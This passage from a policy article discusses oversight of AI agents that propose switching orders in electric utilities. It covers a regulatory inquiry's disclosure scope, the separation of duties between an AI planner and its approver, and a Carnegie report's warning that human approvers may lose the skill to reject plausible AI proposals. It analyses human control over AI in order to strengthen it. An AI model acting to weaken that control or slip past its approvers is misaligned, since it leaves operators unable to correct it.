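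The order is an inquiry and sets no rule on who may approve an action. Its scope is usefully broad, covering systems that only make recommendations as well as those that make decisions. Utilities must also say what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, but that wouldn't reveal whether a planner and its approver run on the same model. The commission could learn far more about separation of duties by asking, for each system, who can refuse its proposals and what information they see.

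The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, published a broader argument, *Load-Bearing*, on 3 December. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare bringing AI into infrastructure with utilities' first connections to the internet in the 1990s, which created security problems that utilities still struggle with. They call for safeguards now, before reversing course becomes too expensive, and address their recommendations to federal and state governments as well as companies.

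Pendleton and colleagues' point about staffing is the most relevant to approval. They expect AI to replace human workers gradually, leaving "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course". The May guidance relies on a person to approve every high-stakes action, and that person has to know the network well enough to reject a plausible order and find another way to relieve the overload. If a utility lets agents write its switching orders for ten years, the person authorized to refuse them may never have written one.
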